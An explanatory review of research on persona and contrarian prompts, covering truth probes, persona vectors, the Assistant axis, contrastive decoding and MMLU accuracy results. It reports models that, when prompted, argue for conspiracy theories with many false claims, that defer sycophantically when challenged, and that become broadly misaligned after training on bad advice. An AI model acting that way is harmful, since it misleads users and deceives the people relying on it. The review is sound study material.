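# How persona and contrarian prompts change a language model's accuracy, calibration and originality

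## What persona and contrarian prompts are, and what they are meant to do

A persona prompt gives a language model a character to speak as, such as a physician or a flat-earther. A contrarian prompt instructs the model to doubt, oppose or look beyond the accepted answer. Either can be a single sentence and needs no retraining, yet it can change what the model answers, how sure the answer sounds and how unusual its ideas are. Whether these changes are improvements depends heavily on the prompt and the task.

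### How one model can speak as many characters

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. (A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.) *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps many times to produce a long answer.

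The procedure doesn't specify who is speaking, so a chat product does this with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave throughout. The user usually doesn't see it. Since the system prompt is part of w₁ … wₙ, every later token depends on it. Shanahan and colleagues argue that if the model has learned its training text well, the most plausible continuation is what someone fitting the prompt's description would reply. Changing the description therefore changes the likely reply without changing the network.

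The game of 20 questions illustrates the point. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because the model never settled on one. On this account, characters work the same way, in that the text so far is compatible with many possible speakers and each new line narrows the range.

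Shanahan and colleagues mostly discuss the raw model, before a company trains it further. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to finished products such as Anthropic's assistant, Claude. On this account, a model learns in pre-training to predict a vast body of text, and so to simulate many people, real and fictional. Post-training then adjusts the model toward replies its developers prefer, which refines one character, the "Assistant". Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, an experiment that compares a persona with "no persona" is still comparing two characters. "You are a helpful assistant" is a persona too, and the one that developers have worked on most. It also changes between versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows system prompts, documented changes to the one in Anthropic's chat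 product between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python" and describes the effect of a role as focusing the model's behaviour and tone. In older documentation, Anthropic also promised "enhanced accuracy" in work such as legal analysis and financial modelling. A role could easily produce the intended tone without improving accuracy. It also has to coexist with other instructions. OpenAI's published rules for its models include a "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction from the company, the developer or the user a level of authority to settle conflicts.

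### One question under three prompts

Take the question "How does cholera spread?" The answers below, like everything a model "answers" about cholera from here on, are invented for illustration.

- Neutral prompt, "You are a helpful assistant": *Mainly through water or food contaminated with the bacterium Vibrio cholerae.*
- Expert prompt, "You are an infectious-disease physician": *Transmission is faecal-oral, chiefly through contaminated water. Ask about recent travel, and start rehydration early.*
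- Contrarian prompt, "You are a Victorian physician who blames disease on foul air": *Cholera rises from the stench of rotting refuse. Clear the refuse and the sickness will leave with the smell.*

The expert answer contains the same central fact as the neutral one, plus clinical vocabulary and advice. It would sound just as authoritative if the fact were wrong. The Victorian answer is wrong, but a reader couldn't tell that from its tone.

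### Four kinds of contrarian prompt

The Victorian physician is only one way to get opposition out of a model. People use the word "contrarian" for at least four different instructions:

| What the prompt does | Example for the cholera question |
|---|---|
| Assigns a persona with false beliefs | "You are a Victorian physician who blames disease on foul air." |
| Tells the model to argue against the evidence | "Make the strongest case that water does not spread cholera." |
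| Tells the model to question the accepted view | "Find an assumption in the standard account of cholera that may be wrong, and propose a testable alternative." |
| Tells the model to disagree with the user or with other models | "Whatever answer the user gives, dispute it." |

A prompt can give a model a persona with false beliefs, or anti-factual persona, without telling it to state falsehoods. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) wrote fifteen such personas, including a medieval physician and a "Victorian miasmatist" (miasma is the foul air once thought to cause disease). Their prompts were as short as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The prompts could describe the character but not dictate its answers or its beliefs about the facts in question. Three models then gave false answers to questions they answered correctly as a helpful assistant,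 so ignorance cannot explain the errors. The researchers kept only questions on which all three models adopted the false belief, so their 8,916 responses show that this can happen, but not how often. Commercial products also use such personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes one from the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI: "You have wild conspiracy theories about anything and everything."

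An instruction to argue against the evidence sets the conclusion in advance, and the model makes the case for it. For example, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told models to persuade people of conspiracy theories. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly uses a forecasting prompt that calls for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

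The same work also has a prompt that leaves the conclusion open. The model receives an earlier chain of reasoning and must produce a forecast by a substantially different route, whatever number results. This is close to questioning the accepted view. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), describes a procedure that also comes close, called Bit-Flip-Spark. The "Bit" is a baseline assumption, the "Flip" challenges it, and the "Spark" is the idea that emerges. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) argues that genuine originality requires identifying and violating assumptions in this way, but it describes this as a step in helping a human researcher think and does not require the AI to break the assumptions on its own.

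When a prompt tells a model to disagree with a user or another model, the result depends on what that speaker said. For example, a model that disputes everything will correctly reject a user's claim that foul air causes cholera. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) uses a more careful version. When several medical assistants give the same answer, it uses one prompt to search for evidence against that answer, then a "devil's advocate" prompt to have the model re-examine the answer in light of that evidence. Such prompts need careful wording because, under a naive challenge, models abandon any answer once an authority questions it. A prompt meant to make a model more independent can therefore make it defer to the challenger instead. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with someone because they said something, regardless of the evidence.

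So a finding about flat-earthers is poor evidence about Bit-Flip-Spark, even though both go by "contrarian".

### Why anyone would want opposition, and what could go wrong

Persona and contrarian prompts are meant partly to counter models' tendency to repeat common answers. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) describes a study that invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that models had derived from their papers. Ordinary chat models produced a narrow "hivemind" of similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, explored a wider range. But no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (a prediction that some effect is absent), which human scientists do more freely. Switching to a second model may not help much, since models trained on similar literature may reproduce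 the same consensus and errors, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Shahhosseini and colleagues partly attribute the problem to post-training, which they think pushes models toward safe replies and away from anything that looks implausible.

If a model assigns a low probability to a good answer, an instruction to oppose the common answer might bring it up. People have also been right to oppose a common answer. In the mid-nineteenth century, the accepted explanation for cholera was foul air, but the English physician John Snow correctly argued that water spread the disease. He supported his argument by counting deaths according to which company supplied each household's water. A contrarian prompt tells the model to disagree but doesn't supply this kind of evidence.

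When a contrarian prompt makes the common answer less likely, it makes all the alternatives more likely, and for most questions far more of those are false than true. If the common answer is correct, any answer that contradicts it is wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes fluent plausibility as only weakly connected to truth, so readers can't rely on the prose to spot these errors.

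In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o talked with Americans about a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure of. When the model argued for the theory, 22.8% of its checkable claims were plainly false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against it. An AI system with web access checked the claims. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger. This may be partly because they had picked theories they already found somewhat credible, which the promoting model supported and the debunking model contradicted. When the researchers added an instruction to use accurate and truthful arguments, the share of false claims in the promoting condition fell to 5.9%.

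A prompt can go wrong without mentioning falsehood. In its retrospective, xAI blamed a system prompt for the antisemitic tropes Grok produced in July 2025. Willison reports that the prompt included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

One response is to accept the falsehoods as raw material for hypotheses. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) describes a system in which one agent speculates and another criticises, with a filter on the criticism and eight rounds of feedback before the system outputs a hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also recommends separating generation from acceptance. This approach works only as well as the critic can recognise bad ideas.

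### Words for judging an answer

Factual accuracy is the share of answers that match a checked ground truth. A model answering as a Victorian physician will have low factual accuracy on questions about infectious disease.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Several formulas measure the gap between the two. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives at "90% sure" are right. A model can be well calibrated but inaccurate, for example if it is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is uncertain. A model that always abstains makes no mistakes, but abstaining also makes a model less useful.

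A fabrication is a claim presented as fact without supporting evidence. Much of the literature calls this hallucination. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that names "Sarah Collins" as the first person to travel to Mars. They distinguish hallucination from creativity, which is deliberate and does not inherently violate accuracy, but they acknowledge that the boundary is unclear when people value hallucinated output for brainstorming.

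The cholera question shows the difference between a guess and a fabrication. Suppose a model prompted to question the accepted view answers, "Perhaps the bacteria survive in dried river silt and reach kitchens as dust." Offered as a proposal to test, this is a guess, and quite possibly a wrong one. If the model adds "as a trial in Dhaka showed" and no such trial exists, it has fabricated evidence for the same idea.

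Novelty is difference from a stated body of earlier work or earlier outputs, and the word means little unless the writer names that body. Usefulness is whether an idea works, fits the task or can be carried out. Shahhosseini and colleagues, following the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, require both for creativity, because novelty alone gives arbitrary ideas and usefulness alone gives redundant ones. They call usefulness "valueness" and include correctness in it.

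### New to whom, and agreed by whom

Boden also distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the mind that produces it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. If a student works out a known theorem unaided, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative.

For a language model, "new to the model" could mean that an idea never appeared in its training text, or merely that its usual prompts never bring the idea out. Either way, the idea may be decades old. The dust hypothesis might surprise everyone who reads it and still have appeared in an old journal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists this as a weakness of language models, which may restate a known idea as novel. Readers are also poor judges of whether an idea is new. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards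 removed, participants scored the conspiracy-promoting conversations higher for information they had not heard before (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale), partly because the model had made some of it up.

"Consensus" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean expert consensus, the view that most specialists in a field hold, or sample agreement, how often repeated answers from one model or several match. In twenty runs of the Victorian physician prompt, the answers would probably all give the air as the cause, so sample agreement would be nearly perfect even though specialists gave up that view long ago.

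Agreement between samples can still be good evidence that an answer is right, at least in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models, answering only when they were unanimous, covered 85% of the problems in the MATH-500 test and got 99.5% of those right. This method relies on the models making different mistakes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined repeated samples that agree on a wrong answer. In the open-weights models it tested (models anyone can download), this agreement was essentially a mechanical effect of taking the most common answer, since some answer has to be the most common. In the GPT-4.1 family, that effect did not explain all of the agreement, which suggests that some errors recur from sample to sample.

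A prompt that tells a model to break with "the consensus" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to agreement among experts or among the model's own samples. If the samples agree on a mistake, breaking with them may bring the model back to the experts' view.

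## What a persona prompt changes inside the model

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that blames cholera on foul air while playing a Victorian physician hasn't lost the correct answer. It is less clear how the model represents the claim while playing the role. It might still represent the claim as false and produce it anyway, or the prompt might change the representation too, so that nothing inside the network marks the claim as false until the conversation ends.

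The evidence mostly suggests that a model given a short persona prompt plays a part without changing its underlying beliefs. The evidence looks quite different when the model has already played the part for several turns.

### How a truth probe works

The main tool here is a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. At each layer, every token gets a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If true statements mostly fall on one side of that space and false statements on the other, a flat boundary between them can classify statements that weren't in the probe's training data.

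Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run each statement through the model and record the activations h at its last token, at one chosen layer.
2. Fit a logistic regression. This finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that σ(w·h + b) comes close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. (σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.)
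3. For a new statement, compute the raw score s = w·h + b. A higher score puts the statement further toward the true side.
4. Rescale, because raw scores from different models aren't comparable. If m_F is the mean score of known false statements and m_T the mean score of known true ones, the calibrated score is (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F).

On the calibrated scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A claim's "lift" is how much its calibrated score rises after an intervention, so a lift of 1 would raise a typical false statement to the score of a typical true one.

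A probe score of 0.4 doesn't mean the model is 40% sure, because the score isn't a probability. A probe picks up whatever separates its two sets of training statements, which could be truth, plausibility or coherence. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "belief" only as shorthand for probe scores together with the model's behaviour under challenge.

### Darwin and the aether

Their experiment used 15 personas: ten historical people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed and 120 on matched topics that the person would have rejected. One of the claims Darwin would probably have believed is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Because both sets are false, truth can't explain any difference between them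 in the probe's output that appears under a persona.

The researchers compared four ways of producing a historical persona, and added a fifth treatment that has nothing to do with history:

- A system prompt gave the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples placed up to 32 biographical questions and first-person answers before the test, without naming the person.
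- Fine-tuning trained the model further on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training started from a short written description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its own, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.
- Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, in this case giving harmful medical advice, goes on to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

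With the system prompt, the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered every question about its name, birthplace and occupation as the character.

To check the probes against behaviour, the researchers put a false claim into the model's own reply and then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They counted how often the model stood by the claim. A separate test asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The results for the three treatments that retrain Llama were:

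| Treatment | Movement of false claims toward "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 to +0.20, relative to the matched false claims | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning made the model a convincing Darwin but hardly changed the probe's scores. After fine-tuning, false claims that the personas would have believed scored 0.43 on average, while claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86. Subtracting the increase from fine-tuning gives the false claims a score of about 0.38 beforehand, so plausible old errors already scored as less false than ordinary falsehoods.

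The model stood by true statements 64.9% of the time, so the 14.2% doesn't mean that it gave in to every challenge. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. Prompting and in-context examples produced even fewer defences than fine-tuning.

In the emergent misalignment row, the +0.28 averages only the two kinds of statement that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Conspiracy theories moved by +0.16 and ordinary factual errors by +0.01. The 56% covers all thirteen kinds of statement in the test. The misaligned models defended false claims of every kind, including ordinary errors that the probe still placed firmly on the false side. So a model can keep defending a claim without much sign that it represents the claim as true.

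Character training is another example of this. Its defence rate was slightly higher than that of emergent misalignment, but it shifted the probe's reading less. The size of that shift is rather uncertain, because character training rotated the direction that separates true from false inside the model and the estimate depends on how one corrects for the rotation. A probe retrained on the new model gave +0.20, while the original probe gave +0.04 before the researchers recalibrated it and +0.39 afterwards. Llama's behaviour is consistent with the larger estimates, since it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after character training.

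The amount of training doesn't explain why bad medical advice changes a model more deeply than a few hundred answers in character as Darwin. Llama trained on 7,049 in-character examples of Ada Lovelace stood by its false claims 3.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model, which was trained on the same number of examples of bad advice.

Marks and colleagues explain the broad misalignment by building on their idea of the Assistant as one refined character. They treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. Someone who hides security holes in code after an ordinary request for help is more likely to be malicious, so training on such replies makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same replies are no longer evidence of malice, and the broad misalignment doesn't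 appear.

Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that role-play retrieves a character the model already contains without changing its picture of the world, whereas emergent misalignment does change that picture. These accounts are compatible if the effect depends on who is supposed to be speaking. A prompt that names Darwin gives the model a part to play, while training on bad advice changes the default speaker, so there may no longer be an honest Assistant to disagree with what is said. This explanation is speculative, and character training on Llama already makes the distinction less clear.

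### What a prompt does move

A system prompt also changes the model internally. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this with the "protection gap", which is the change in probe score for claims the persona would have believed minus the change for matched claims it would have rejected. Under system prompting on Llama, the gap was +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

The protection gap of +0.86 and the lift of +0.05 are on different scales. The gap appears to be in raw probe scores, before the rescaling to 0 and 1, so it doesn't mean that prompting moved the aether claim 86% of the way to truth. Character training, for instance, has a gap of +0.56 on the raw scale and +0.20 on the calibrated one. For the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the paper reports a prompting gap of only +0.033 on the calibrated scale, with 9 of the 15 personas showing a positive gap.

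"Protection" is also a fairly literal description, because the system prompt lowered the raw scores of every type of statement. Claims the persona would have believed fell by 0.91, claims it would have rejected fell by 1.88, and simple truths that hold in every era fell by 2.38. On these figures, Darwin's errors also moved away from the true side, but by less than everything else. The breakdown comes from layer 30 of the network, though, where the researchers' own check found that the probe did no better than chance on statements in chat format. The +0.86 gap comes from layer 56, where the probe works well, so it is better supported than the breakdown.

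To check whether the probe was only detecting what Darwin would say, the researchers trained a second probe to tell the believed claims from the rejected ones. It succeeded 95.2% of the time, but its direction in activation space was almost unrelated to the direction for truth (their cosine similarity was −0.003, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The network therefore seems to represent what a period endorsed separately from what is true, as we would expect if it were playing a role.

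Some of the effect may occur without a persona. In the version with in-context examples, Llama showed a gap of +0.88 after 32 facts about the right person, +0.67 after facts about other historical people and +0.33 after neutral encyclopaedia facts. These figures are also from layer 30, so the same caution applies.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

A different experiment makes the actor look much less detached. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B with yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded its activations at the "Yes" or "No". They then summarised the probe's readings in a margin score:

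margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's raw score for an answer to question q and the sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means that the probe mostly ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and a negative margin means that it ranks them the wrong way round.

The warm-up was an "opposite day" prompt, which instructed the model to give the opposite of every real answer and included two examples. The margin turned negative. This proves little by itself, because a probe trained on ordinary questions might have learned to detect the answer the model is expected to give, which for those questions is also the true answer. The researchers therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that tracks the facts whether or not the model is supposed to invert them.

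They used this stricter probe on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for general facts, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so the probe placed wrong answers to those questions on the factual side.

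The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern. The percentages below measure how often Gemma itself answered correctly, which an appendix calls "behavioral performance", and not how well the probe did:

| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
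| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, then, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong and still knew its basic science. An instruction to invert everything damaged general facts, and a character with odd beliefs damaged mainly the subject of those beliefs. (The consciousness row is the hardest to interpret, since the question set has to assume an answer to "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences. The researchers added the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less open to dispute.)

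The reversal seems temporary. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings shifted with each speaker. One extra turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the chakra readings much of the way back. Replaying a conversation that Gemma had never taken part in produced about as strong a reversal as having Gemma hold the conversation itself. Science-fiction stories, even one about a language model that becomes conscious, had a much weaker effect. This suggests that the model's part in the conversation matters more than the subject. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing at that moment. The effect also seems to require a fairly capable model, since the 12B version of Gemma showed it and the 4B version barely did.

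Both teams describe role-play, but the probe's reading moves slightly in one experiment and reverses in the other. They used different models and questions, which might be enough to explain the discrepancy. Sturgeon's team also read the probe on a bare statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen's read it on an answer in the model's turn. That probably isn't the main reason, because Sturgeon's team found much the same when they repeated their scoring with the statement in the model's turn.

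A more promising explanation is that the contexts differ. A system prompt tells the model that it is Darwin, and the in-context examples supply his biography, but neither has the model assert anything about the aether. By the end of the chakra conversation, the model has already made strange claims in several turns, and the next token has to fit those turns too. If this is right, a persona should affect the model's representations more as the conversation goes on, and experiments that ask a single question after a persona prompt will underestimate the effect. Probing the Darwin persona after ten turns of defending the aether would help settle this.

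A probe's readings are less reliable when researchers use it in contexts less like the one they trained it in. Probes can also fail to detect the falsehoods of anti-factual personas.

### Directions for characters

A direction in activation space can represent a character as well as truth. Researchers can find this direction by averaging a model's activations while it answers questions in character, then subtracting the average while it answers the same questions out of character. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that points from ordinary behaviour toward the character. They can then push the model toward the character by replacing its activations h with h + αv as it writes, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the character.

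When v stands for a single trait, such as sycophancy, researchers call it a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait. The position of the prompt's last token along the vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply, before the model starts writing.

Such traits are more like habits of answering than a stock of memorised answers. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove an impolite persona from Llama-3.1-8B. With one standard method, a measure of how much of its earlier rude replies the model could still reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But a score for how well the model had forgotten the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, because its new replies were rude in different ways.

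In a larger study, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan, answering 240 questions under five system prompts per role. They averaged the activations for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. The direction of greatest variation was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end of the range.

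The Assistant axis is the model's average activation when it responds as its default self, minus the average over all the roles it fully played. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on whatever character the prompt named, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style regardless of the prompt. The axis probably forms during pre-training, since the directions were nearly identical in a version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained.

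The map also shows why expert personas and anti-factual personas are such different interventions. An unsteered model told to be a lawyer would typically reply that it was a language model that could provide legal advice, so it still presented itself as the Assistant. In two of the three models, a zealot or a fool was among the roles least like the Assistant. An expert prompt therefore seems to require a much smaller shift along the axis, though distance along it doesn't directly measure accuracy.

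Models also drift along the axis without a persona prompt. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the Assistant end when answering coding and how-to questions, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's own nature. Lampinen's team replayed a conversation of this last kind, about consciousness, so such drift may partly explain why their probe reversed.

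A stable direction for a role doesn't guarantee that one can steer a model with it. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, extracted vectors for six occupations from two small models by subtracting the default activations on each question from the activations in role. They repeated the extraction 30 times per role and could match every vector to its own role, even for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, whose answers overlap heavily. When they added the vectors during generation, Qwen2.5-7B gave answers fully in role up to 22.8 percentage points more often than with no steering. Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 7 points, although its vectors had passed the same tests. The vector alone didn't beat an ordinary role prompt on either model, and on Llama it did about 20 points worse.

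A direction's effect can change during a conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed Gemma along one direction with no context, it moved toward "yes" on questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push moved it toward "no".

### Turning the prompt up

Steering of this kind requires access to the model's internals. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adjustable control that needs only the model's output scores. The paper argues that prompts are often too weak. For example, a model told to act as a six-year-old still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius.

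The method, contrastive decoding, runs the model twice for every token, once with the persona's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run yields a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Normally a function called softmax turns the scores from the persona run into probabilities. The dial first adds a multiple of the difference between the two runs:

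p_α = softmax( z_sys + α (z_sys − z_def) )

Here z_sys is the scores under the persona prompt, z_def is the scores under the default prompt, and α is the strength. At α = 0, the formula gives the model's ordinary distribution under the persona prompt. Equivalently, p_α is proportional to p_sys × (p_sys / p_def)^α. When α is positive, the added factor raises the weight of tokens that are more likely under the persona prompt than under the default prompt, and lowers the weight of tokens that are less likely.

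Suppose a model playing the Victorian physician is about to name the cause of cholera and has only two words to choose from, with invented scores. Under the default prompt, "water" scores 6 and "air" scores 1. Under the persona prompt, "water" scores 4 and "air" scores 3. The persona cuts the lead of "water" from 5 points to 1, but at α = 0 the model still picks "air" only 27% of the time. At α = 1 the scores become 2 for "water" and 5 for "air", and the model picks "air" 95% of the time.

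In one test, Qwen-2.5-14B was prompted to play a student who is bad at mathematics. With the prompt alone, it got 91% of grade-school problems right, barely worse than when it played a good student. Amplification cut its accuracy to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. Accuracy with the prompt alone varied widely between models, and a 32B version of Olmo got only 19% right. So when a persona prompt has little effect in an experiment, the reason may only be that the model's default Assistant is strong.

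Contrastive decoding changes the choice of token after the network has calculated its scores for that step, so it can produce wrong answers even when the network's own scores are higher for the right ones. The drop to 11% is therefore not evidence that the model lost its ability to do arithmetic.

Raising α can also have unwanted effects. At α = 2, the same Qwen model's score fell from 92.5% to 75.5% when it played the good student. Llama-3.1-8B, told to answer questions only within one field, accepted 98.9% of legitimate questions at α = 0 but 43.9% at α = 2. Replacing the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behaviour, an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, kept acceptance at 97.1% at α = 2, but the model then refused fewer of the questions it should have refused. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1. The method also roughly doubles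 the computation.

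## Factual accuracy under expert and everyday personas

People usually write expert personas hoping for better answers, but a one-line persona such as "You are a lawyer" usually has no measurable effect on factual accuracy. This would be expected if a short persona prompt mostly gives the model a role to play and leaves its knowledge unchanged. Larger losses occur with long persona descriptions, with irrelevant personal details, and in one case with a character who didn't think the task was her job. A contrarian prompt therefore has to reduce accuracy noticeably more than other personas do before the loss can be attributed to its contrarian content.

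### 162 roles and no winner

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the other 50 were relationships, such as "mother" and "friend". A prompt either gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") or to its listener ("You are talking to a fireman"). The control was the question with no role at all. The paper first appeared in 2023, but its later version covers nine open-weights models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

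None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no significant difference, and a few lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" on Mistral. No role measurably changed Qwen2.5's accuracy at either 7 or 72 billion parameters. Matching the role to the subject, such as using a lawyer role for law questions, helped only slightly.

Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role separately for each question would raise accuracy significantly. But this is nearly guaranteed with 162 attempts at a four-option question, since even blind guessing would hit the right answer at some point. The gain is useful in practice only if the role can be picked in advance. They tried several automatic selectors, including classifiers they trained for the purpose, and these often did no better than choosing a role at random.

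Personas have some effect beyond that of rewording a prompt. Because models react even to trivial rewordings, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases on every model and dataset. But the evidence from Zheng's team suggests that personas don't reliably improve results.

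### A loss on MMLU

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a clear loss of accuracy. They gave six models 12 personas. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a humanities scholar, and the other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths. The shortest mathematician prompt was "You are a mathematician", and the longest used about 150 tokens to describe the character's expertise and habits, such as double-checking every calculation.

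The headline result is that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. These figures seem to describe Qwen2.5-7B alone, because it scored 71.7% in the paper's fuller results and no other model scored as high. Those results cover five of the six models:

| Model | MMLU, no persona | Expert matched to the subject | Average of all 12 personas |
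|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

(The two R1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen with further training on the output of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.)

"No persona" here means the model's default system prompt, which for Qwen includes "You are a helpful assistant". Emptying the system prompt, without adding any character, lowered Llama's score by 4.4 points.

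None of the models wrote anything in this test. The researchers supplied the persona, then five example questions with their answers, then the real question, and read off the probability of each letter as the next token:

answer = whichever of A, B, C, D has the highest P(letter | persona, examples, question)

Scoring models by the probabilities they assign to the answer letters avoids penalizing those that know the answer but format it badly. However, a persona can lower the score by shifting probability between letters, even if the model would have given the right answer in words. The method also leaves the R1 models no room to reason, which their extra training was meant to help them do.

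On the social-science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The study had no social-science expert persona, so it used the helpful assistant instead. With that same persona, Llama still got 68.0% on MMLU's miscellaneous questions. It's hard to believe that describing a helpful assistant removed Llama's knowledge of social science but left most of its miscellaneous knowledge intact. A bias toward particular answer letters or a scoring error seems more likely.

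Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on when a model acquires each ability. A model learns facts in pre-training, and tone, format, refusals and instruction-following in post-training. Because a persona is an instruction, on this account it strengthens tone, format and refusals but interferes with factual recall.

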